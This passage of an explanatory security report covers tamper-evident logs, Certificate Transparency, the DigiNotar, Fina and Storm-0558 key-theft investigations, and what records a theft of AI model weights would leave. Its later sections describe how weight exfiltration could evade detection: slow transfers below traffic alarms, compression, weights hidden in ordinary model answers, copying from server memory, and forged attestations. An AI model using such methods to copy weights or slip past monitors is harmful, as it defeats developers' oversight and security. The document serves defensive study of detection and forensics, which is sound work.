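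The last row of the table is the most troublesome. An intruder who understood the system would leave the logging service running but stop it from receiving his requests. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attack might go unlogged, and that a clever attacker might even log a fake attack hours after the real one.

Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines regularly write each other's latest hashes into their own logs, so that an intruder would have to alter several logs consistently. Exchanging hashes among DigiNotar's eight CA servers would have offered little protection, because the intruder soon had administrator rights over their Windows domain. DigiNotar would have had to send the hashes to machines outside that domain.

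Ma and Tsudik detect truncation differently, using a single authentication code for all the log's entries. The server mixes each new entry's code into this overall code, then erases the entry's own code. To cut off the last 50 entries undetected, an intruder would need the overall code as it was 50 entries earlier, which no longer exists. Like the chain, this protects only entries written before the break-in.

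One version of their method also lets anyone check the log without a secret key. On a laptop of the time, the fastest variant they tested took about 5.6 milliseconds per entry, and checking 10,000 entries took 21 seconds. At 5.6 milliseconds per entry, logging the 198 rogue certificates that Public-CA issued in one evening would have added about a second of work.

### Trees instead of chains

These designs protect a company from an intruder, but outsiders still have to trust the company. DigiNotar kept its break-in secret for weeks, so browser makers would have had reason to doubt a log that only DigiNotar controlled. Outsiders need to check the log themselves, which is slow when the chain is long. To confirm that the latest hash of a million-entry chain covers entry 1,000, someone has to recalculate nearly a million hashes.

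A Merkle tree reduces the work by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with four entries, e1 to e4, the software first hashes each entry:

L1 = H(e1), L2 = H(e2), L3 = H(e3), L4 = H(e4)

It then hashes the results in pairs, and finally hashes the two pairs together to get the root, which depends on every entry:

P = H(L1, L2), Q = H(L3, L4)

Root = H(P, Q)

Suppose a website's owner wants to know whether e3 is in the log. The log's operator gives them two hashes, L4 and P. The owner computes L3 from e3, combines it with L4 to get Q, and combines P with Q. If the result equals the published root, e3 is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and the owner doesn't need to see the other three entries.

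A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. When this log had just two entries, its root was P. Someone who wrote down P can later ask the operator to prove that those entries are still there. The operator supplies Q, and the checker confirms that H(P, Q) equals the current root. If the operator had since changed or removed e1, the current tree would no longer contain P, and nobody could feasibly find a Q that makes H(P, Q) equal the current root.

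An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds one level. A proof takes two hashes in a log of four entries and three in a log of eight. Thirty levels are enough for 2³⁰ entries, or just over a billion, so a proof in a log of a billion certificates takes about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total less than a kilobyte. Consistency proofs are similarly short.

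If outsiders had been saving the roots of DigiNotar's log, nobody could have restored an old backup and added new entries to it without failing the next consistency check. A dishonest operator could still show different people different trees, each internally consistent. People can expose this only by comparing the roots they receive. Because the operator signs each root, two conflicting roots are proof of misconduct.

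### Certificate Transparency

The DigiNotar and Comodo break-ins prompted engineers at Google to start work on Certificate Transparency in 2011. It is a system of public, tamper-evident logs, built as Merkle trees, in which browsers expect certificates to appear. Google started the first log in March 2013, and browser makers, CAs and other companies now run logs.

Before issuing a certificate, a CA normally sends several logs a preliminary version containing the website's name, the public key and the serial number. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is its operator's promise to add the certificate within a set time, currently at most 24 hours. The CA puts these timestamps into the final certificate, and the browser checks them when someone visits the site.

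The logs would be of little use if browsers accepted unlogged certificates, because an intruder could avoid submitting his. When browsers refuse them, he has to log a certificate for it to work, and the website's owner can then find it.

If every browser had enforced this in 2011, the intruder at DigiNotar could still have obtained timestamps for his Google certificate, since anyone can submit a certificate to a log. But the certificate would have appeared in the log by the evening of 11 July, more than three weeks before the mass interception began in Iran, and Google could have found it and had it revoked.

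Fox-IT could also have counted the rogue certificates much more easily. The logs would have contained the serial number of every rogue certificate that could work in a browser, including those the intruder had deleted from DigiNotar's databases. If a rogue certificate copied a genuine one, including its serial number, Fox-IT could have told them apart by their public keys. Browsers would have rejected any certificates the intruder hadn't logged, even if nobody had found them.

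Certificate Transparency would have helped less with the Dutch government's main worry. Some of Qualified-CA's certificates were for signing documents, which doesn't involve a browser. Others secured automatic connections between government computers, and the software at either end might not have checked for timestamps.

### Enforcement and log design in 2025 and 2026

Chrome has required proof of logging for all newly issued certificates since April 2018. Safari has a similar rule, and Firefox added one on desktop in February 2025 and on Android in November 2025. In general, Chrome and Safari require timestamps from two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, while Firefox requires two. Requiring several logs prevents one careless or dishonest operator from hiding a certificate alone.

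Most programs that look up website addresses over encrypted connections, however, don't require proof that a certificate was logged, according to the incident report *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) by Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company that runs logs itself.

The logs are also moving to a newer design that splits the Merkle tree into blocks called tiles. This should make the logs faster and easier to run and shorten the wait before a certificate appears in them. In 2025 Chrome accepted timestamps from these logs only alongside one from an older type of log, and Google planned to complete the move by the end of that year. An official second version of the standard, published in 2021, was never widely adopted.

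A harder problem is the size of signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Cloudflare, one of the most efficient standardised types takes up 2,420 bytes, while the most popular type today takes up 64. Each log timestamp contains a signature, so if logs switched to the larger type, the signatures in two timestamps would take up 4,840 bytes instead of 128. The certificate's other signatures and keys would grow as well, which gives designers a strong reason to look for a more compact way to prove that a certificate is in a log.

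### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Public logs don't help if nobody reads them. On 18 February 2024, a Croatian CA called Fina issued a certificate without Cloudflare's authorisation for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of Cloudflare's service for looking up website addresses. Fina issued eleven more, the last on 26 August 2025, and submitted them to the public logs. The first public report that Cloudflare lists is a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025.

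Cloudflare didn't notice first, although it offers its customers alerts about certificates issued for their sites. It gave three reasons. Its alerts didn't work for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It had too many names and certificates of its own for staff to review by hand, and it hadn't built good enough filters. The alerts were also so numerous that it hadn't turned them on for all its domains. Even after the post on Hacker News, staff misjudged two reports sent through the company's vulnerability programme. The team took up the matter on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list.

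Fina said it had made the certificates for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong addresses. This is plausible. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* notes that people often misuse 1.1.1.1 in tests, and the certificates named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.". Fina had also revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour. But three were still valid when the case became public, and Fina did not revoke them until 4 September. One had been valid since 24 May.

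Once Cloudflare started looking, the logs let it identify nine certificates within an hour and a half of the mailing-list message and publish details of all twelve the next day. It also checked the logs for unauthorised certificates for its other names and found none. Fox-IT, by contrast, could not give a total for DigiNotar after a year of work.

The logs couldn't show whether anyone had used the certificates. Fina said that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify either claim. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, and when it reviewed past internet routing, it found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1. But it acknowledged that it could not reliably detect an attacker positioned between a user and its servers.

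Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android didn't, and most of the programs that might have accepted a certificate for 1.1.1.1 didn't require logging. If Fina had not submitted the certificates anyway, they would probably have gone unnoticed. Later that month, Cloudflare added a public dashboard for certificate logs to its Radar service, which should make such cases easier to spot for anyone who checks it.

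### Actions that bypass the log

A tamper-evident log can reveal changes to its entries, but not actions that were never logged. The intruder at DigiNotar, for example, might have bypassed the certificate software and got signatures directly from the HSM. If so, a chained log in the certificate software would have remained intact without recording those signatures.

A log kept in the HSM itself would have been better, because the attacker could not bypass the HSM. Even a simple count of each key's signatures, which nobody could reset, would have let Fox-IT check whether the certificate software's log was complete. The Dutch state could also have learned from it whether the government keys had been used for any unexplained signatures during the eight-hour gap, though not what had been signed.

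Even a log in the hardware security module (HSM) would miss signatures made elsewhere with a copied key. Certificate Transparency still works in that case because the victim's browser will reject a certificate without proof that it was logged. This check works because website certificates are useful only if other people's software accepts them, whereas copied model weights can be used without that acceptance.

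## Microsoft's search for how a signing key was stolen in 2023

The evidence at DigiNotar shows an intruder using signing keys on the company's own machines. In 2023, an espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into other people's email. Microsoft worked out fairly well what the group had done with the key but never established how the group got it.

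Outsiders know the case mainly from Microsoft's posts and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, gathered information from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, several victims and rival cloud companies, and linked Storm-0558 to the Chinese state.

### A consumer key that opened business mail

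When someone logs in to an online email service, the login system gives their browser a token, a signed statement of who they are. The mail server checks the signature with a public key, much as a browser checks a certificate. Anyone with the private signing key can make a token in any user's name, and the server will accept it without a password.

Microsoft had separate signing keys for consumer accounts and for business and government accounts. Storm-0558 had a consumer key created in 2016, which Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to that process. It also had no automatic alert for ageing keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

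A consumer key should not have worked on government mail, and Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and organisational accounts in one place. Its software library checked that a token's signature matched a published key, but not that the key was meant for that kind of account. When the mail system switched to the common list in 2022, its developers wrongly assumed that the library did both checks. Anyone holding the stolen key could then open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations. Microsoft doesn't know when the group discovered this.

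### An alert at the State Department

The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023, its security staff saw unusual access to its mail, and on 16 June a rule they called "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. The rule used a log named MailItemsAccessed, which records which programs open items in a mailbox and when. State knew which programs normally did this, and an unexpected one was reading mail. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but State investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

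State had this log only because it paid for a premium licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had one. CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI, reports that the two agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed the activity. CISA later imitated the group's mail downloads in a test and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. But the licence alone would not have been enough, because few organisations analysed this very large log in detail.

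### Which tokens the group forged

Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen genuine tokens, probably with malware on victims' devices. British investigators spent two days collecting devices on that theory, without result. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) describes how the company's analysts then compared the credentials used in the mail system with the login system's records and found no matching tokens. DigiNotar's daily test worked the same way, comparing certificates with orders. On 26 June Microsoft discovered that the 2016 consumer key had signed the tokens.

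The group's choice of key made the forgeries easy to recognise. No Microsoft system signs business tokens with a consumer key, so investigators could search the logs for that combination. After Microsoft revoked the key, the group kept trying to use it, and these failed attempts helped show which accounts it was targeting. Fox-IT had no such marker at DigiNotar, where the intruder's certificates had the same signatures as genuine ones.

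Microsoft also obtained the malware the group used to sign tokens, and found no trace of a break-in at its own signing system. Together, these findings are good evidence that the group had a copy of the key.

The evidence is weaker for tokens that the group may have used elsewhere. The key could also have worked on other Microsoft applications, and on other companies' applications that accept Microsoft logins. Microsoft told the Board it was confident that only Exchange Online was affected, based on extensive log analysis and its tracking of the group. Its first post on the case (Microsoft, 2023) was more cautious and named the only mail services where it had *observed* forged tokens. If the group had used a forged token on another company's application, only that company might have a record of it.

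The published dates for blocking the key also conflict. The Board writes that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but also that Microsoft did not discover the misuse until 26 June. Microsoft's dates are more credible. Microsoft reports that it blocked tokens signed with the key from business mail on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked the remaining consumer tokens on 3 July.

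### Whose mail the group read

The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the group compromised 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The people affected included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Board gives no total for the messages taken from all the victims, and nobody knows how many were taken from British organisations.

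Microsoft believes its count of the people targeted is exact, which is plausible because a forged token has to specify the account it opens. But finding all the accounts took time. Microsoft first reported three affected accounts to the British authorities and later found more. The State Department identified six of its own accounts by 19 June, then six others. Although it had the best logs of any victim, it learned of a thirteenth only from the contents of a rented server that the group had used.

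Investigators knew much less about what the group had read. Microsoft switched on detailed logging for victims without the premium licence, but it could not recreate the data it had not collected earlier. It told the Commerce Department that the group had got in on 21 June, but later logs put the date at 6 June. Commerce received only some of the logs it asked for and could not fully assess the damage.

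The start of the campaign is uncertain too. Microsoft dated it to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because logs were normally kept for only 30 days. Microsoft's date is 32 days before State's report, suspiciously close to that limit. The date may still be right, since a server that the group used specifically for its tokens first appeared that day. Microsoft also lists eight proxy servers that the group used earlier, the first from 9 March, but they don't prove that the group was already reading mail with forged tokens.

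### How the key left Microsoft

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, as varied as an insider taking the key when it was created and a quantum computer breaking the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it.

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation. By its account, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program. The dump should not have contained secrets, but a timing fault left the key in it. Someone then moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where Microsoft's scanners missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft called this the "most probable mechanism",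 but admitted that it had no logs of the theft because of its retention policies.

Storm-0558 had been in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It got in through an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft had bought the year before. The group had probably compromised the engineer's computer before the purchase. Microsoft believes that the group was looking for information about identity systems. This was the only other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network that Microsoft knew of. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a link to the stolen key, but Microsoft had no direct evidence of one.

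On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction to its original post saying that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It said the timing fault affected whether a dump could leave the signing system, not whether the dump contained the key. Contrary to the original post, moving dumps out of that system had not been standard practice, although no rule prohibited it.

Microsoft kept a broader version as its "leading hypothesis", in which operational errors let the key out of the signing system and the group reached it through the engineer's account. The Board found no evidence for this version either, and reported that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The key could have left the system at any time between its creation in 2016 and the first forged token in 2023. It is also unknown whether the group took other keys, though Microsoft saw no sign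 that the group had used any and replaced all the consumer keys that were valid at the time.

Microsoft could reconstruct the key's use much better than its theft because the group had to present its tokens to Microsoft's mail servers. Each login created a record, and most of these records were only weeks old when the investigation began. The theft may have happened only once, years earlier, and could have been on any system that had ever held the key. A thief could run stolen model weights outside the developer's systems, which would leave the developer with only the harder task of searching for evidence of the theft.

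### How long the logs would have had to last

The Board concluded that Microsoft lacked the logs or other forensic data to determine how or when the key was stolen. It recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and the systems that hold them. It also recommended that they keep these logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and keep some valuable logs for ten years or more.

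The table shows how far back logs would have reached on 16 June 2023, when the State Department contacted Microsoft, under several retention periods. To cover the theft, they would have had to reach back to the break-in of April to August 2021, if the group took the key then. The retention periods come from rules for different kinds of log, so the table compares only their lengths.

| Logs kept for | Oldest entry on 16 June 2023 | Covers the 2021 break-in? |
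|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the standard practice described to the Board | 17 May 2023 | No |
| Six months, the Board's minimum for customers' access logs | December 2022 | No |
| Two years, Microsoft's later minimum for security logs | 16 June 2021 | Only the later part |
| 30 months, the US federal rule for Microsoft audit logs | December 2020 | Yes |
| The key's active life and two more years, the Board's advice for key systems | 2016 | Yes |

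Two years of logs would not have reached back to the crash of April 2021. Two years is long enough if a company replaces its keys every few months and notices a theft reasonably soon, but this key was about seven years old. Keeping logs for longer would have helped only if the debugging environment had recorded who copied files from it.

### Microsoft's replies and later changes

The Board judged that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It especially criticized the delay in correcting the crash-dump story, which Microsoft had acknowledged to the Board in November 2023 was inaccurate. Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". It later declined to describe its deliberations about a correction, citing legal privilege. In the correction, it said that the new information didn't change its advice to customers and that it had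 found no further victims.

That reply is fair about the stolen mail. But the Board has the better argument about the key, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause would also have believed that it had fixed the problem. Microsoft had said in July 2023 that its improvements since 2016 would disrupt the methods it thought the group could have used, but nobody can properly test that claim without knowing which method the group used.

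The Board credited Microsoft with full cooperation. Joyce (2024), a Board member, was more positive about the company's response, writing in *Cyber Safety Review Board* days after the review came out that he had seen "significant effort" to improve security at Microsoft.

Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) states that the company now creates, stores and automatically replaces its login signing keys in HSMs. That should keep the keys out of a server's crash dump, though an intruder might still sign with them while they remain in the HSM, as at DigiNotar. By April 2025 Microsoft had also moved its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware protects from the rest of the system. By November 2025 it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign business tokens as well.

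Microsoft also reports progress on stateful validation, which means checking a token against a record of the tokens issued. A mail server that did this would have rejected Storm-0558's forgeries despite their valid signatures. By Microsoft's own figures, 72% of its services met its standard log format by November 2025, and six of its seven main categories of security log met the minimum retention period.

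None of these changes has revealed how the key was stolen. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still refers to attack routes that "we suspect the actor used". As of June 2026, the latest update on Microsoft's page about the theft was the March 2024 correction.

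## What records the copying of model weights would leave

An AI developer that suspected its model weights had been stolen would, much like Microsoft with its signing key, have to rely mostly on its own records of where the weights were and who had accessed them.

Investigators would want to know who could have reached the weights, who read them, who moved a copy out, and who has run the model since. Account and login records help to show who could have reached the weights, and storage logs show who read them. Network records may show a copy leaving. The developer's query logs cover use of the model on the developer's own machines, but not use of a copy elsewhere.

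Evidence that helps answer one of these questions may be of little help with the others. A strange login on an inference server (a machine that runs the model for users) would prove that someone could have read the weights, but not that anyone did. Similarly, the intruder's access to Root-CA didn't prove that he had signed anything there.

### Signing keys and weights compared

| | Signing key | Model weights |
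|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | At a well-run CA, in a few HSMs | In storage and on every server that runs the model |
| Does using it require copying it? | No, the HSM signs on request | Not for someone who queries the developer's servers, but running the model elsewhere takes a full copy |
| Does misuse produce something that others see? | Usually, because a browser or server has to check the signature | Often not, because the thief can keep the model's answers private |
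| Can the owner revoke it? | Yes, if other software stops trusting it | No, a copy keeps working |
| How large is it? | A few kilobytes at most | Up to several terabytes |

A signing key can stay inside an HSM because signing is a small enough job for the device to do. Running a large model takes many specialised chips, which need the weights in their memory, and some of the machines may belong to other companies. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, as available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. Other companies could therefore hold some of the logs an investigator would need.

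Weights are easier to investigate than keys only because they are larger. Someone could send a signing key in a short email, but moving several terabytes of weights over a network takes at least hours and may take months.

If an intruder used a stolen password to query the model instead of copying its weights, the evidence would be in the developer's record of requests, which the developer may not keep for long. Anthropic has offered many customers "zero data retention", according to *Previous goals*, its archive of completed security plans. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest report, describes a move towards keeping data for 30 days on the most capable models. Even with 30-day retention, an investigator who started two months after the misuse would be too late to read the requests.

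### Who could have reached the weights

An investigation could start with the list of people who have permission to open the weights, but that list would leave out others who could copy them. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to add himself to the list or bypass the need for permission. People who maintain the machines may also be able to reach the weights without being on the list. Anthropic's risk report defines a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access to the machines rather than permission to read the files, it could include administrators and maintenance staff at a cloud company who have never asked to see a model.

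In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a widely used report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on the ways attackers could reach model weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises its main figures in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, estimates how feasible each is for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five levels of security. It was meant to help developers prevent theft, but its list also shows how many possibilities an investigator would have to consider, since a log that rules out one attack may contain no evidence about the other 37.

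A later RAND report applies the same approach to "algorithmic insights", the ideas behind a model, and lists 44 ways to steal them. According to the report, insights are harder to protect than weights because they are more widely spread. Even if a developer could prove that nobody had copied its weights, it might not know whether someone had learned how to train a similar model.

### From training storage to the inference server

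Each step in the handling of model weights, from training to use, can leave a record. During training, the software saves the weights at intervals as checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. The developer eventually chooses one checkpoint, often converts it to a format that is cheaper to run, and puts it in storage. Inference servers load it from there and keep it in memory until they shut down.

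| Step | What a record can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets permission to open the weights | Who asked, who agreed, the reason and the time limit | What the person then did |
| A machine reads the files from storage | The account, file, time, amount of data and machine | Whether the data stayed on that machine |
| The machine gets the key to decrypt the files | The machine or account, the key and the time | How much it decrypted afterwards |
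| An administrator logs in to a server that holds the weights | The account, the time and perhaps the commands | What happened if he switched off the logging |
| Data leaves the network segment | The sender, recipient, time and number of bytes | What the data was |

A developer doesn't get all of these records automatically. Cloud storage services often log changes to settings by default but log individual reads only if the customer turns this on, because a busy system produces so many entries. Network equipment may record only a sample of the traffic. It may also leave out the amount of data sent, as DigiNotar's firewall apparently did, so an investigator can't tell whether a connection carried a short status message or a terabyte of data.

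Key releases are easier to review because there are fewer of them. However, a server usually keeps a decryption key in memory for a while, so it can read many files after a single release. A log of key releases would show which machines could decrypt the weights during a given period, but not how often they did.

The most worrying case is an intruder who takes over a server that has already loaded the model. Because the server read the files and obtained the key earlier for a legitimate reason, perhaps days before, copying the weights from its memory adds nothing to the storage log or the key log. The only remaining evidence is the network traffic and the administrator session on the server, which the intruder may be able to hide unless the server sends its log entries straight to a machine the intruder can't reach.

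### How routine loading hides an extra read

A theft may not stand out even in a complete storage log, because inference servers read the full weights whenever they restart. If a model runs on 500 servers and each restarts once a day on average, the log records 500 full reads a day, and a thief who reads the files once through the same account adds only one more.

The best way to find the extra read is to compare the log with an independent record of server starts, much as DigiNotar's daily test compared certificates with orders. Every full read should match a server that started at that moment, but some loads fail halfway and begin again. If one load in a hundred does this, about five reads a day, or 1,825 a year, have no matching start, and the investigator has to find the thief's among them. The investigator would first check those that went to a machine outside the group of inference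 servers.

Partial reads are harder to interpret. Developers often split a large model across several machines, each of which loads only its own part, so a log full of partial reads is normal. But those reads could also add up to a complete copy on a machine that shouldn't have one. Many systems also keep temporary copies of the weights close to the servers so that the weights load faster. A machine that loads from one of these copies may not appear in the central storage log.

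A developer can avoid the problem of routine reads by storing a decoy, a file that looks like model weights but that no legitimate program opens. Even a single read of it is suspicious. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4, mentions such "honeypots" among the company's monitoring tools. A decoy can reveal that someone was looking for weights, but a thief could copy the real files without opening the decoy.

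### How long a terabyte takes

The time needed to move a copy is its size divided by the transfer rate. A one-terabyte copy is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 100 megabits a second, the speed of a good home connection, the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 100 days and averages less than one megabit a second.

The largest models take longer to move. Anthropic's risk report refers to "multi-terabyte" weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model like GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion 16-bit numbers, or 3.6 terabytes. Moving that much would take 80 hours at the faster rate and 360 days at the slower one.

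To notice either copy, a developer needs a limit on outbound traffic that suits the speed of the transfer. Suppose an alarm goes off when a machine sends more than 100 gigabytes in a day to an address with no known purpose. The faster transfer of one terabyte would trigger it after two hours and 13 minutes, with a tenth of the data gone, but the slower one would never trigger it. To catch the slower copy, the developer would have to set the daily limit below 10 gigabytes or add up the traffic over a longer period. With a limit of 200 gigabytes in any 30 days, the alarm would go off after 20 days, with a fifth of the data gone.

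Such limits are hard to set on traffic to users. Brown and colleagues consider a service that sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users. On their figures, this comes to about 3 terabytes a day, almost the size of the model itself. An extra 10 gigabytes would add only a third of one percent. If each user also received one image, the daily total would be 153 terabytes.

Measuring each server's traffic separately makes copying much easier to detect. If 1,000 servers shared the 3 terabytes of text equally, each would send 3 gigabytes a day, and an extra 10 gigabytes from one of them would more than quadruple its traffic. But the same 10 gigabytes spread over all the servers would add only 10 megabytes to each, so the developer needs to monitor both the individual servers and the total.

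Retention matters as much as the limit when no alarm goes off. The records must go back to the first day of a transfer to show all of it, so the developer must keep them for the length of the transfer plus the time until someone starts to investigate.

| Investigation starts | Records needed for the 22-hour copy | Records needed for the 100-day copy |
|---|---|---|
| When the transfer ends | 1 day | 100 days |
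| 60 days later | 61 days | 160 days |
| Two years later | 731 days | 830 days |

If a developer kept its network records for 30 days, the usual period for Microsoft's logs in 2023, an investigator who started on the day the slow copy ended would find records of only its last 300 gigabytes. After two years, the records would be gone whether the copy had been fast or slow. A theft of weights could well stay hidden that long, until someone found the model running elsewhere.

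### Why a small transfer proves little

A thief could compress a model before copying it, so even complete records showing that only 100 gigabytes had left the network would not rule out the theft of a one-terabyte model. Developers often run models in a format two or four times smaller than the original.

Brown and colleagues argue that a thief can compress model weights further than a developer can, because the thief can repair much of the damage with additional training after the theft. They claim that compression by a factor of 16 to 100 is possible "with minimal trade-offs", which would reduce a transfer from months to days. Their test results support a more modest claim. They compressed a small model of 1.5 billion parameters about fourteenfold, and after repair it scored 54.9% on a broad knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters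 fell from 70.5% to 65.5% with about fivefold compression, and to 48.5% with about tenfold compression. The larger model got much less repair training, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

Their highest figure, 160, comes from a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, but not how well the compressed model worked. Larger models may be easier to compress, as they suggest, but this evidence doesn't establish that a frontier model could be compressed by a factor of 100.

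Even a factor of ten would matter. It would reduce the 100-day transfer to ten days. Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for the chance that a transfer escapes notice, where *p* is the chance of detection on any one day and *T* is the number of days:

P(undetected) = (1 − *p*)^*T*

If the developer has a 5% chance of noticing each day, a 100-day transfer has a 0.6% chance of finishing undetected, and a ten-day transfer has a 60% chance. The formula uses the same daily chance of detection however much data moves, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The example still shows why a defence that relies on the size of the weights becomes much weaker when they shrink.

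A partial record is ambiguous for the same reason. If the logs show 300 gigabytes leaving, the thief may have taken less than a third of a one-terabyte model, which is probably of little use. But the 300 gigabytes may also have been a compressed copy of the whole model, or the rest may have left by another route or before the oldest surviving record. If the data was encrypted, the network records would show how much left but not which of these happened.

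Records are also weaker evidence against insiders, who may have permission to use the weights. An engineer who loads them for an approved experiment leaves genuine records of the approval, the read and the key release. Investigators can use the log to prove that he had the data, but not that he kept a copy. If a second person had to approve the access, they can at least check the stated reason against the work he did. This helps less if the two colluded or if the second person approved every request without reading it.

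Some copies never cross the monitored network. At a gigabyte a second, someone could copy a terabyte to a drive in about 17 minutes and carry it out of the building. The useful records would then be things such as door logs, camera footage, and lists of which drives were in which machines. Without such lists, a data centre might never notice a missing drive, and if it throws away broken drives, it would also need proof that each one was destroyed. A stolen drive is less dangerous if its contents are encrypted and the decryption key isn't on it.

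### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An inference server has to send answers to users, so a developer can't block all of its outgoing traffic. Several researchers have therefore considered an intruder who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in small variations in the model's wording. Network records would show only normal-looking answers sent to normal-looking accounts.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes detecting such tampering through inference verification, which means checking that a given model, running correctly, produced a given text. A trusted server can repeat a request and compare its answer with the one the user received. But two honest servers can produce different texts from the same request, because tiny differences in their arithmetic sometimes change a word.

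A developer that raised an alarm at every difference would get too many false alarms, but one that ignored small differences would miss a thief who worked slowly. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this by combining evidence from many answers into a running score called an e-process. The score starts at 1, and each checked answer multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1 if the server is honest. A theorem then guarantees that an honest server's score has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the monitoring continues.

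A made-up example shows how weak evidence accumulates. Suppose 2% of an honest server's answers differ from the trusted copy, and 3% of a compromised server's do. A difference multiplies the score by 3/2, and a match multiplies it by 97/98. For an honest server the average factor is exactly 1:

0.02 × 3/2 + 0.98 × 97/98 = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

If the server is compromised, the score tends to grow, and at its average rate it reaches 100 after about 2,100 checked answers, though no single answer would have justified an alarm.

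Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested their method on four models against two kinds of hidden transfer, one of them designed to be especially hard to notice. The guarantee against false alarms depends on the normal rate of differences, measured on traffic known to be harmless, being the same on the monitored servers. A software update or a different type of chip could change that rate. For an investigator to use the method, the developer must keep the requests and answers or check them as they happen, because nobody can repeat a deleted request.

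### Releasing weights only to approved machines

A large model doesn't fit in an HSM, but a developer can come close to the same protection. It stores the weights only in encrypted form and gives the decryption key only to machines that can prove what software they are running. This works in four steps:

1. When a server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software that it loads.
2. A chip in the server signs this hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. The signed statement is called an attestation.
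3. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
4. If both are in order, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected memory of that machine can open.

The key service can record every key it releases or refuses to release, with the time, the model, the identity of the chip and the hash of the software. Suppose the record shows 400 releases, all to chips in the developer's inventory that were running approved software. If the hardware works as intended, no other machine could have decrypted the stored files, so an unexplained read of those files is much less alarming. An investigator would have 400 releases to check instead of the 182,500 reads in a storage log.

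The record ends when the approved software receives the key. If an intruder exploits a fault in that software, the key request still comes from a properly attested machine, just as the requests to DigiNotar's HSM came from a genuine CA server. The weights are also more exposed than a key in an HSM, because they must be readable inside the protected memory of every machine that runs the model. The software there is large and changes often, while an HSM does a few simple jobs.

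The arrangement makes loading a model slower, because the machine has to encrypt data that moves between its main processor and the specialised chips. Once the model is in the chips' memory, producing an answer usually takes only slightly longer than it otherwise would, although the delay can grow when many chips have to exchange data. A bigger burden for a research company may be that somebody has to approve each new version of the software, and that engineers can no longer look inside a running machine to find a fault.

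Attested hardware also has known weaknesses. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected memory by observing a machine's behaviour, and others have done so with physical access to its components. Some obtained the secret key that signs the attestations. Someone with that key can make an unprotected machine look genuine, and the key service would then record a release to that machine as normal. The developer also depends on the chip's manufacturer and on whoever can add a program to the approved list. Changes to that list need their own log, and preferably a second person's approval.

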